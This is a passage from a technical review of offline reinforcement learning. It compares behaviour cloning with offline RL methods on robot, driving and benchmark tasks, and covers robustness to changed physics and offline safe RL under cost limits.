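Offline RL had a clearer advantage when the test differed from the recordings. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on fixed goals, then tested them on sliding the lid after a goal that traced circles, squares and digits. The clone got stuck on several shapes, while the offline RL policies largely completed them. In another test, the researchers removed every sliding trajectory that began in the middle of the table from the training data. The clone's score there fell from 0.791 to 0.764, while the offline RL scores did not fall.

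Offline RL could also reuse data from other tasks, after the researchers recomputed the rewards for the new goal. IQL scored 0.601 at pick and place when trained on that task's own data, but 0.842 when trained on sliding and lifting data, from which it had learned to grasp the lid more reliably. However, adding pick-and-place data to the sliding and lifting data lowered IQL's lifting score from 0.863 to 0.684.

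### Turning values into actions

In practice, collecting more expert data and cloning it often beats offline RL, according to Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* Researchers usually attribute offline RL's weaker performance to poor value estimates. Park and colleagues tested that explanation in 15,488 training runs, varying separately how much data the value function and the policy received.

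The method of deriving a policy from learned values often mattered more than the method of learning those values. With the same value functions, an objective in the style of TD3+BC matched or beat IQL's weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with exploratory data, the TD3+BC-style objective scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99.

Weighted cloning can waste data because its weights are exponential. A record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with e², so a few records can dominate training and the policy overfits them. Weighted cloning also cannot produce an action outside the range of the recorded ones, even if the value function correctly assigns a higher value to a slightly stronger push than any recorded.

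Park and colleagues found a second weakness that offline RL shares with cloning. They trained policies offline with IQL, let them continue learning online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the online training improved actions only in states that the policy itself reached, not in the recorded states. The offline policies were apparently already about as good as they could be in the recorded states, and their failures came from unfamiliar ones, as a clone's do when it drifts away from the data.

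Pessimism does not solve this problem, because it discourages unfamiliar actions but does not teach the policy what to do in an unfamiliar state. Better coverage does help. IQL generally improved when Park and colleagues added noise to the experts that collected the data, even though the recorded actions were worse. This agrees with the drawer experiments, which used different tasks and a different algorithm.

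They also tried correcting actions at run time by moving each one a small distance in the direction that raises its estimated value. This takes one extra line of code and no retraining, and it improved results on many tasks. But someone has to choose the step size, and a large step would move the action into regions where the value estimates are unreliable.

### A large reported win in driving

The most striking result in favour of offline RL comes from *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025). The paper used about 200,000 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of real traffic, to train CQL and a clone with the same network architecture. In simulated tests on 1,000 unseen scenarios, CQL succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%, while the clone succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%. The abstract reports 3.2 times the success rate and 7.4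 times fewer collisions, although the detailed results give 3.1 and 7.6.

Both methods learned from the same human driving, but only CQL received a hand-built reward. This function rewarded progress along the route, penalised discomfort, and gave its largest weight to a penalty for coming within 2.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. CQL therefore had a designer's knowledge of what makes driving dangerous, which the human drivers did not supply. The result supports offline RL where someone can write such a reward, but it is not evidence that CQL learns more than cloning from driving records alone.

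The simulator made the task easier for both methods. Each policy received ten points from the path the human driver was about to take, which would include any swerve around an obstacle. Guillen-Perez calculated the accelerations and steering angles in the data by running the simulator's own vehicle model backwards, so the physics in training and testing matched exactly, which they would not in a real car.

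The clone was a weak baseline. It predicted a single next action and was trained by minimising squared error. It failed in more than four out of five scenarios and sometimes drove in circles. A diffusion or flow policy that executed short sequences of actions (chunking) would have been a more demanding comparison.

Even CQL's driving was far from safe. Its 41 collisions in 1,000 scenarios amount to about one every three and a half minutes, if each scenario ran for its full nine seconds. In at least 41% of scenarios it did not succeed, but did not collide or leave the road either, which suggests that it often made too little progress.

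### Comparisons from 2026

Offline RL now uses flow policies too, and it usually starts by training a clone. In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026), each policy trains for 300,000 steps of pure cloning and then a million steps of offline RL before any online practice. *VGFM* (2026) combines value maximisation with a cloning term at every step of the flow, the kind of objective Park and colleagues recommended. It reports strong results on most tasks in OGBench, a widely used set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems.

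The OGBench data record a robot wandering or playing with objects, not experts performing the test task, and the researchers add the goals and rewards afterwards. A plain clone is unlikely to do well on such data, so good OGBench scores mainly confirm the second half of the three-way rule. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026), which tests a method on 40 of these tasks and four real-world ones, likewise recommends offline training for demonstrations of mixed quality and for a robot's own failed attempts.

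The best recent evidence from real robots concerns a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one such model for a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Four of its tasks took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes. Human evaluators gave each stage of a task 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a flawed or repeated one and 0 for a failure. The average scores on these four tasks were:

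| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations | 0.68 |
| Cloning, then adding successful live runs | 0.73 |
| Offline RL | 0.79 |
| Offline RL, then online RL | 0.91 |

Offline RL improved on the clone by 0.11 and also beat the version that had learned from new live runs. However, the clone was trained only on demonstrations. Offline RL started from that clone and also used successful and failed runs by earlier policies, along with recordings in which people deliberately explored how the robot could fail. The result shows the value of being able to use such data but doesn't separate it from the value of the algorithm. Collecting the data required running imperfect policies on real robots.

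The largest gain came from online interaction, which is impossible with only logged data. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for vision-language-action models. Demonstrations made early training faster and more stable, but the best final performance still required online RL, especially in unfamiliar situations.

The evidence supports starting with cloning when the log contains consistently good demonstrations, and adding offline RL as a second stage when the log also contains failures, mixed skill or data from related tasks. Neither the OGBench studies nor the fleet experiment compares a modern chunked clone with an offline RL method on the same expert-only log, so it is unclear whether offline RL still has an advantage in that setting.

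Expert logs may also vary in quality even when every demonstration succeeds, because some can take twice as long as others. Park and Levine built this variation into OCBench's scripted demonstrations so that researchers could study whether RL learns to finish tasks faster. A clone would reproduce the whole range of speeds, whereas a discounted reward for finishing gives offline RL an incentive to favour the faster demonstrations.

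### Tuning without live tests

In the medium AntMaze, tuning mattered far more than the choice between tuned CQL and cloning. Kumar and colleagues did this tuning without running the policies, by watching the estimated values during training:

1. For the maze and hand tasks, train with several strengths of pessimism and keep the weakest one for which the values do not diverge.
2. If the values keep falling as training continues, treat this as overfitting. Add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and use an early version of the policy from just after the values peaked.
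3. If the values rise and then settle, treat this as possible underfitting and add a regulariser that lets the network use more of its capacity.

Kumar and colleagues gave cloning an advantage by reporting the best clone found at any point in training, which takes live tests to identify. CQL still won most of the comparisons, so offline tuning can work.

The same procedure can also make a policy worse. It lowered CQL's score from 141.5 to 127.0 in the driving game Enduro, and from 105.8 to 98.5 in Q*bert. Someone with only a log would have seen well-behaved value estimates in both cases and had no reason to reject the change. Estimating each policy's return from the log is a possible check, but it has its own difficulties.

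Many published results depend on live tests that a user may not be able to run. Park and colleagues tuned the extraction step separately for each setting, so their result of 15 out of 16 applies to well-tuned methods. Guillen-Perez's first attempts with CQL diverged before he found settings that worked. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found cloning preferable when the budget for online evaluation is small.

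Selecting a policy is hard with cloning too, since validation loss is a poor guide to success. But offline RL adds a reward function, a value network and a degree of pessimism, each of which involves more choices that can be made badly. Small differences between policies are also hard to confirm. Reliably distinguishing success rates of 53.2% and 55.9% would take more than 5,000 test runs of each policy.

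Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of describing a real arm's state and actions. Six of the 48 combinations of offline RL method, task and description led to violent crashes, while none of the 16 cloning combinations did. On the lid-lifting task, cloning worked best with absolute joint positions as actions and joint velocities in the state. IQL crashed with that same description, and reached its winning score of 0.880 only when its actions were changes in joint position.

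## When the environment has changed, which approach holds up?

Someone whose log comes from a different environment can ignore the difference, hedge against it with a robust method, or correct for it with a small sample from the target environment. At the junction, ignoring the difference leads to choosing the slippery ledge, while hedging and reward correction lead to choosing the long way only with suitable settings. Tests on simulated robots provide broader evidence, but the studies below examine hedging and correction separately.

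### Hedging against altered physics

To evaluate RFQI, their robust offline method, Panaganti and colleagues trained policies on a log from a standard simulator, then tested them after changing the simulator's settings. They averaged each result over 20 random seeds. Their main baseline, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), uses the same network design as BCQ, which restricts a policy to actions like those in the log. RFQI adds the robust update to that design, so comparing it with FQI nearly isolates the update's effect.

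In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, RFQI earned 75% more than FQI when there was a 40% chance of noise disturbing each action. It also coped better with changes in the force of the pushes. The approximate returns for two simulated running robots were:

| Robot | Change from the source | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
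| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

Robust training did not always help. RFQI and FQI performed similarly when Hopper's motors had a different range or its thigh joint was stiffer, and when Half-Cheetah's joints had different damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the logs contained too little experience relevant to those changes.

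In CartPole, RFQI performed about as well as a soft-robust version of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, even though the DQN version had trained online in several altered simulators and RFQI had only a log from one simulator. In Hopper, RFQI beat a soft-robust version of DDPG, also trained online, when the leg joint became stiffer.

A robust policy should get a lower return than a non-robust one when the environment hasn't changed, as at the junction, where the long way returns 2.5 less than the ledge in the source building. The Hopper results show little sign of such a loss. RFQI's return of 3,000 with altered damping was almost the same as its return in the unchanged simulator, and Panaganti and colleagues mention no loss against FQI at the source settings. TD3 did well near those settings and deteriorated faster than RFQI further from them, but it had collected a million steps of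 online experience, so its early lead doesn't measure how much return is lost to robustness. Hopper may also have a steady gait that works under both sets of physics, whereas the robot at the junction must choose between routes.

RFQI's large gains may come partly from a shorter effective horizon rather than from protection against stiffer joints. The best radius for both CartPole and Hopper was ρ = 0.5. As described earlier, RFQI's update in a deterministic simulator like these multiplies the discount factor by 1 − ρ. Here that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.495 and shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about two. Such a short-sighted policy can still work because RFQI chooses among actions like those of the competent policy that produced the data, and it may benefit from relying less on distant value estimates. Running FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 would test this explanation,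 but the experiments used 0.99 for both methods.

Panaganti and colleagues chose the radius by trying values from 0.2 to 0.6. Someone who has only a log from the source environment cannot run this search in the target environment. The best value also varied by task, and for Half-Cheetah it was 0.3.

### A common test for correction

Methods that use a target sample were hard to compare for years because researchers built their own altered environments. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, introduced a shared benchmark with 122 target tasks:

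- Four walking and running robots face friction or gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the normal level. In other tasks they have joints with a restricted range or limbs of a different size.
- A four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze after someone has moved the walls.
- A simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball with shortened fingers, or with an index finger and thumb that bend only a half, a quarter or an eighth as far as usual.

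The target log holds 5,000 transitions for the robots and the hand, and 10,000 for the mazes. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert policy in the target environment.

No method did best on every kind of change. The method that did best on the walking robots failed on the mazes and the hand, where DARC, the classifier-based reward correction, was among the best. Bigger changes were not always harder to handle. For example, almost every method did well on a four-legged robot whose ankles had lost 80% of their range. In these tests, the learner could practise in the source environment, the target environment or both.

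Lyu and colleagues also tested four methods with fixed logs from both environments, on a four-legged robot with altered friction and a two-legged one with restricted foot joints. Two were ordinary offline methods, IQL and TD3+BC, trained on the combined logs. The two specialised methods were BOSA, which ignores source transitions that are unlikely under a learned model of the target, and DARA, the offline version of DARC. The ordinary methods beat the specialised ones on some tasks. Lyu and colleagues mostly used one group of settings for each method, so better tuning might change the ranking.

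This baseline partly accounts for the change, because half of every training batch comes from the target log. With a million source transitions and 5,000 from the target, each target record appears 200 times as often as each source record. The same weighting at the junction would average the two slip rates, 5% and 40%, and give the ledge a value of 7.75. That is much closer to the truth than the 9.18 from simple pooling, but still above the long way's 7. The target trips would need more than 71% of the weight to reverse the choice.

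### Scores by type and size of change

More detailed scores for fixed logs come from *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which tests LoDADA, the filter that compares source and target records within clusters. Policies of middling skill recorded both logs. Averaging its published scores over the robots gives:

| Change in the target | IQL on both logs | DARA | LoDADA |
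|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity × 0.1 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 36.4 |
| Gravity × 0.5 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| Gravity × 2 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 32.8 |
| Gravity × 5 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 34.3 |
| Friction × 0.1 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Friction × 0.5 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| Friction × 2 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 45.7 |
| Friction × 5 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 26.8 |
| Altered limbs or torso, medium | 26.6 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| Altered limbs or torso, hard | 19.3 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

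Reward correction did not raise the average score across the 32 gravity and friction tasks. DARA, which corrects rewards, averaged 27.7, and IQL without any correction averaged 28.0. DARA gave the correction a weight of 0.1 here, so the result is consistent with the junction calculation, where a small weight barely lowered the ledge's value.

LoDADA averaged 37.7 on those tasks and helped most when gravity was very low or very high, but its scores varied widely between robots. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 71.1 against IQL's 20.9 with five times the normal gravity, but 10.0 against IQL's 23.7 with a tenth of the normal friction. IQL also scored higher on a two-legged walker with doubled friction, by 72.9 to 62.0. LoDADA did worse than IQL on 5 of the 32 tasks.

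The scores are better for comparing methods within a row than for comparing rows. Hopper's expert score, for example, is 3,234.3 in all eight gravity and friction settings, the same as in its local-noise tests, where the target keeps its normal physics. Hopper, a one-legged robot, may be physically unable to reach that score under five times normal gravity. Every method scored below 10 in that setting, but the scale could be part of the reason.

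LoDADA also had an advantage in tuning. Its developers chose the number of clusters and the strength of one penalty separately for each task, picking from six combinations for the walking robots. Someone who cannot test policies in the target environment has no obvious way to choose these settings.

### How much of the gain comes from filtering?

LoDADA's penalty on actions unlike those in the target log is a form of cloning, and some of the gain may come from that instead of the filter. The same paper separates these effects on eight tasks, four with altered friction and four with altered gravity. The average scores were:

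| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| IQL on both logs | 34.4 |
| IQL with the penalty | 36.4 |
| LoDADA without the penalty | 36.1 |
| LoDADA without extra weight on target-like source records | 37.2 |
| LoDADA | 39.6 |

Adding only the penalty to IQL gives about two fifths of LoDADA's improvement. The rest comes from the filter and the weighting, so both parts seem useful, though the differences are small for tests with five seeds.

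The published comparison doesn't include a plain clone of the target sample, so we cannot tell how much the million source transitions added to the target data. According to Lyu and colleagues, the medium-level policies that recorded the target data perform at about a third to a half of expert level, and LoDADA's average of 37.7 is in that range. A clone might do much worse than those policies, since it would have only 5,000 transitions to learn from.

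Replacing the medium-level target log with an expert's raised LoDADA's average on the same eight tasks only slightly, from 39.6 to 41.1.

LoDADA also did well outside the walking tasks. In six medium-sized mazes with moved walls, it averaged 66.5 or 69.4 depending on the source log, only 5% to 8% more than the next best method. Lyu and colleagues had found mazes almost impossible for methods that practised in the source. LoDADA may have done better because the source logs already contain journeys through a maze, whereas an agent that practises from scratch rarely reaches the goal and so rarely earns any reward. On the pen and door tasks, LoDADA averaged 50.3 and the next best method averaged 41.3.

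### Good data from a different machine

In the experiments of Qiao and colleagues, the demonstrator's skill mattered more than the choice of correction. They reversed the usual roles by using a source robot with one or two damaged joints, most of them almost locked, and a standard robot as the target. The target log was a tenth of a standard dataset, typically about 100,000 transitions. In each test, the demonstrators for the two logs were equally skilled.

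The version of their DVDF filter below adds its value score to IGDF, an earlier filter based on dynamics alone. Each score is an average over four robots:

| Skill level of both logs | IQL on both logs | DARA | IGDF | DVDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.2 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Early training | 30.4 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Medium | 58.2 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Half medium, half expert | 64.4 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 89.5 |
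| Expert | 78.4 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 94.0 |

Going from medium to expert logs raised IQL's score by about 20 points without any correction. DVDF's largest gain over IGDF, about 21 points, came from logs that mixed medium and expert data, which makes sense because selecting for quality can only help if some records are better than others. Random logs contained little worth selecting, and DVDF did slightly worse than IGDF on them. When the source robot had altered body parts instead of damaged joints, DVDF raised IGDF's average from 52.0 to 59.9.

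The direction of the change may have helped, because a standard robot can make roughly the same movements as one with a locked joint, although it may need different motor commands to hold that joint still. The reverse is harder, because no commands will reproduce an expert's gait if it depends on a joint that the target robot cannot bend.

Expert source data were less reliable in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, where the standard robot is the source and the altered robot is the target. With fixed logs and five times the normal friction, IQL and BOSA scored lower with expert logs than with weaker ones. When the learner could also practise briefly in the target, expert source logs often led to worse policies than logs from medium-level or partly trained agents. In those tests, methods that lowered the value of unsupported actions could beat methods that cloned the source expert.

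A likely reason is that an expert's log covers little beyond one good way of moving under the old physics, while a weaker agent's log includes stumbles and recoveries that may resemble ordinary movement in the target environment. Qiao and colleagues' larger target logs may have made up for this narrow coverage, because they also came from experts and held about 20 times as many transitions as the benchmark's.

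### Demonstrations without rewards

A company with only expert demonstrations from last year's model cannot run RFQI, LoDADA or DVDF, because all three need rewards. One way to prepare for change without rewards is to reweight the recorded states. Ordinary cloning minimises the average copying error over the log, so it can neglect situations that were rare there. A robust version minimises the error under the worst mix of those states, with a limit on how far the mix can differ from the log.

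Suppose 5% of the recorded steps were on wet floor and the rest on dry floor, and a small network can produce either of two clones:

| Clone | Error on dry floor | Error on wet floor | Average with 5% wet | Average with 40% wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 8.6% |
| Second | 2% | 5% | 2.15% | 3.2% |

Ordinary cloning selects the first policy. If up to 40% of steps in the target environment could be on wet floor, the robust version selects the second, which is 0.2 percentage points worse in the source environment but could be 5.4 points better in the target.

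This kind of hedging deals with changes in how often situations arise. It assumes that the expert's action in each situation is still right, and it cannot give weight to situations missing from the log. The junction has only one state, so reweighting has no effect, and a robust clone of the source building's expert still takes the ledge. Avoiding the ledge requires rewards, demonstrations from the target or some other evidence that the ledge has become a bad choice.

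### Hedging and correction on separate tracks

None of these four papers tests hedging and correction on the same tasks. The Panaganti paper includes no method that uses target data, and the other three include no worst-case robust method. The LoDADA paper argues that robust methods tend to be too cautious, but its experiments do not test that claim.

Comparing scores across the papers would be misleading, because the training data and the size of the changes to the environment differed. RFQI's return of 3,000 on Hopper with damping changed by 30% would be about 93 on the benchmark's scale. LoDADA's best Hopper score under altered gravity or friction was 43.7, but those settings were changed by a factor of at least two.

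A fair test would give both approaches the same 5,000 target transitions. The robust method could use them to set its radius, just as the designers at the junction could use 20 trips to set limits on the failure rates. The test should also include a policy cloned from the target sample, and report scores in the unchanged environment to show how much performance is lost there by hedging.

Good performance in the source environment would not be enough to choose between the candidates. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, a filtering method did well in the target environment but poorly in the source, while DARC learned a fairly good source policy but struggled in the target.

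All the experiments in these four papers move from one simulator setting to another, except Liu and colleagues' work with a real four-legged robot, described earlier. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may be more complicated, because several can occur together. Their benchmark changes one property at a time, but an older robot on a new floor may have worn joints, weaker motors and less grip all at once.

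## Can a policy learned only from records be trusted to respect safety limits?

A policy can earn a high return and still do harm. Suppose a robot that slipped on the ledge could get up, finish its trip and earn the full 10. Cloning would still copy the ledge route, and conservative offline RL would give it the highest value. A robust method would also select it, because a slicker floor would no longer lower the return. None of these methods includes a separate limit on harm.

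A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each safety violation, as Guillen-Perez did for near-collisions, but it is hard to predict which penalty will lead to an acceptable number of violations. In offline safe RL, the designer instead sets a limit on violations directly.

### Adding a limit to offline learning

The usual approach makes the penalty adjustable. With a cost limit κ, it solves

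minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of [ return − λ × (cost − κ) ]

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training raises it while the policy's estimated cost is above κ and lowers it when the cost is below κ. In the source building, at λ = 50, the ledge is worth 9.5 − 50 × 0.05 = 7, the same as the long way. Under a strict limit of 0.02 slips per trip, the best policy takes the ledge on 40% of trips, slips on 2% of all trips, and earns 8.0 on average.

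With only a log, a method has to estimate the cost using a second Q-function, or *cost critic*, trained on safety costs instead of rewards. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) points out that errors matter more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward estimate only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be accurate enough to compare with a fixed limit. If the ledge's true slip rate is 5%, about one log in eight will show two slips or fewer in 100 ledge trips. A method that relied on the slip rate in such a log would take the ledge every time and slip at least two and a half times as often as the limit of 0.02 allows.

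*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) treats the problem as a repeated game in which one player chooses policies and the other adjusts λ. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies from the game. At run time, the robot picks one at random and follows it. The mixture can meet the limit on average even if some of its policies break it.

Adding a rule to stay close to the data creates another problem, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe. If the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that matches it closely will copy some of the unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe trajectories avoids this but may also delete useful, high-reward parts of them. Their method, CPQ, treats unsupported actions as if they were unsafe:

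1. Train a generative model of the recorded actions and use it to detect actions unlike those in the log.
2. Train the cost critic, and push its estimates for these unfamiliar actions above the limit.
3. Train the reward critic with the usual Bellman update, but count the future value of any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit as zero.
4. Choose actions with high estimated rewards, again counting those over the limit as zero.

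COptiDICE instead learns a weight w(s,a) for each state-action pair, equal to the share of time the new policy would spend on that pair divided by the pair's share of the log. The policy's expected cost is then the average of w × c over the log. For instance, a policy that always takes the ledge gives each ledge record a weight of 1.26 and every other record a weight of zero, so its estimated slip rate is 5 × 1.26/126 = 0.05. The method searches for weights that give a high reward, stay fairly close to 1 and satisfy the limit. The weights must also be consistent with the recorded transitions, so that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it.

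Lee and colleagues found that limiting this estimate alone could lead to serious violations, so they limit an upper bound on it. To compute the bound, an imagined adversary reweights the records to make the estimated cost as high as possible while staying within a KL divergence of ε from the original data. If the adversary reweights only the outcomes on the ledge, ε = 0.01 gives an upper bound of 0.084, which is under a limit of 0.10, but ε = 0.04 gives 0.12, which exceeds it.

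Two other approaches need no cost critic. The first clones only the trajectories that stayed within the limit. The second, the *Constrained Decision Transformer* (CDT), predicts actions from the recent history, a target return and a cost budget. In training, the return and budget are set to the reward and cost that followed in the recording. At run time, the designer chooses them, so one trained model can serve several limits. This is useful because, according to *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most offline safe methods assume that the limit never changes after training.

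Both approaches can produce an unsafe policy from trips that avoided a slip by luck. Of the 126 trips in the junction log, 121 had no slip, and 95 of those used the ledge. A clone of the 121 trips takes the ledge 78.5% of the time and slips on 3.9% of trips in the source building, almost exactly as often as a clone of the whole log. It would break the limit of 0.02 even though none of the trips it copied had a slip. Of the 96 trips with a return of 10 and a cost of zero, 95 used the ledge, so a CDT will take the ledge almost every time if the designers ask it for that return and cost.

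### The DSRL benchmark

The standard test for these methods is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected more than 75,000 trajectories for 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots avoid hazards or obey speed limits, and eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes. The other nine are driving tasks from the simulator MetaDrive. To obtain varied data, the researchers trained several safe RL algorithms online under different limits on safety violations and removed near-duplicate trajectories.

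DSRL reports two normalised scores:

normalised reward = (return − lowest return for the task) / (highest return − lowest return)

normalised cost = cost / κ

A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method was safe, followed by its average reward and cost in each group of tasks. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ and BEAR, two ordinary offline methods that keep the policy close to the data.

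| Method | Safe tasks, of 38 | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe trajectories | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
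| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| Cloning everything | 7 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |

Cloning safe trajectories, the simplest method, was safe most often, although it earned little reward. CPQ was safe on 20 tasks, but on 14 of them its normalised reward was 0.04 or lower. This is weak evidence of safe control, because a car that never moves also causes no collisions. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute both extremes to errors in the cost critic. Underestimates lead to almost no penalty during training, and overestimates make the policy too conservative.

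Longer tasks seem to be harder to keep safe. The task of driving a car in a circle is almost the same in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, but Safety-Gymnasium has longer episodes and shorter time steps. Behaviour cloning on safe trajectories had a cost of 0.84 in the Bullet version and 1.38 and 3.38 in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Compounding error may be part of the reason, though the benchmark does not isolate its effect.

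DSRL also includes filters that degrade the logs in controlled ways. The first removes trajectories at random densities, and most methods became less safe with less data, although CDT was fairly robust. The second removes selected trajectories. Removing high-reward, low-cost trajectories left mainly risky examples of success, and policies in the Bullet tasks tended to become riskier. Removing high-reward, high-cost trajectories made policies safer.

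The third filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having a high reward and a low cost. This simulates bad behaviour that happened to end well, like the lucky trip up the stairs. With this filter, CPQ's results in Safety-Gymnasium became much worse.

The pass mark is lenient because it applies to an average. Each score averages 180 episodes, from three training runs at each of three cost limits. A method with normalised costs of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.4 would average 0.97 and count as safe, despite exceeding the strictest limit by 80%. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the benchmark limits average cost per episode and does not require every state to be safe. Its own method learns which states are safe but has to be scored on the same average to allow comparison. Liu and colleagues also tuned every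 method with live tests in the simulator, which someone with only a log could not run.

### Classifying whole trajectories

Cloning the safe trajectories discards the information in the unsafe ones. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use both, without a cost critic or a Lagrange multiplier. Their method, TraC, works as follows:

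1. Label the safe trajectories with the highest returns as desirable. Label all unsafe trajectories, and the safe ones with the lowest returns, as undesirable.
2. Clone the whole log to get a reference policy, π_ref.
3. Give each trajectory the score ψ = Σₜ γᵗ α log [ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ], where α is a positive constant.
4. Train π so that desirable trajectories get high scores and undesirable ones get low scores.

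The score ψ is positive when the new policy makes the recorded actions more likely than the clone does, and negative when it makes them less likely. The training loss is that of a binary classifier, with 1/(1 + e^−ψ) as the predicted probability that the trajectory is desirable. Once a bad trajectory has a very low score, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. By contrast, directly minimising the log-probability of bad actions would be unstable, because a logarithm has no lower bound.

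At the junction, suppose the designers label the 121 trips without a slip desirable and the five slips undesirable, and give the two groups equal total weight. Together, the five slips then outweigh the 95 good trips along the ledge, so training shifts the policy towards the long way. Cloning only the 121 good trips would hardly change the policy.

TraC stayed within the cost limit on all 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks but exceeded it on some Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its average reward and cost were 0.61 and 0.52 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, 0.53 and 0.55 in MetaDrive, and 0.40 and 0.92 in Safety-Gymnasium, where the average cost was close to the limit. Its average reward was higher than that of the policy cloned from safe trajectories in all three groups, and nearly three times as high in MetaDrive.

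In tests on three tasks, the method worked best when trained on both desirable and undesirable trajectories. Training only on desirable ones worked less well, and training only on undesirable ones usually produced very low rewards, because the policy learned what to avoid but not what to do. Starting from the clone was also essential, since without this step the average cost in the Bullet tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71 and the reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

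### The strongest results of 2026

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest pass rate. Its diffusion-based method, SDGD, met the limit on 36 of the 38 tasks. Every task used a limit of 10, stricter than most of the original DSRL limits, which run up to 80. CAPS and CCAC, two other methods that adapt to different limits, met it on 21 and 20 tasks. SDGD also earned the highest reward of any safe method on 21 tasks.

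*DexDICE* (2026) achieves safety on 31 of 38 tasks with much less labelling. It learns from ten safe trajectories, ten high-performing ones and a large unlabelled log, without rewards or costs. This suits a company whose engineers can recognise good and safe driving but cannot write a formula for either. Its 31 is not directly comparable with SDGD's 36 because the paper uses a revised version of the benchmark data.

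These results are far better than those of the first offline safe methods, but a policy that passes can still cause some harm. If each contact with a hazard counts as 1, a limit of 10 permits an average of ten contacts per episode. That may be acceptable for a robot brushing against soft obstacles, but not for a car among pedestrians.

### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Ordinary offline RL can sometimes be safe without any cost limit, and even with a meaningless reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents. On several datasets for Hopper, two strongly pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, still learned to hop well. They often beat both a behaviour-cloned policy and the policy that had collected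 the data, and they stayed upright for longer.

The explanation is that the recording stops when Hopper falls, so the log contains little or nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything missing from the log and therefore avoids actions that lead there. The easiest way to stay within the recorded states is to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying within the states and actions in the data.

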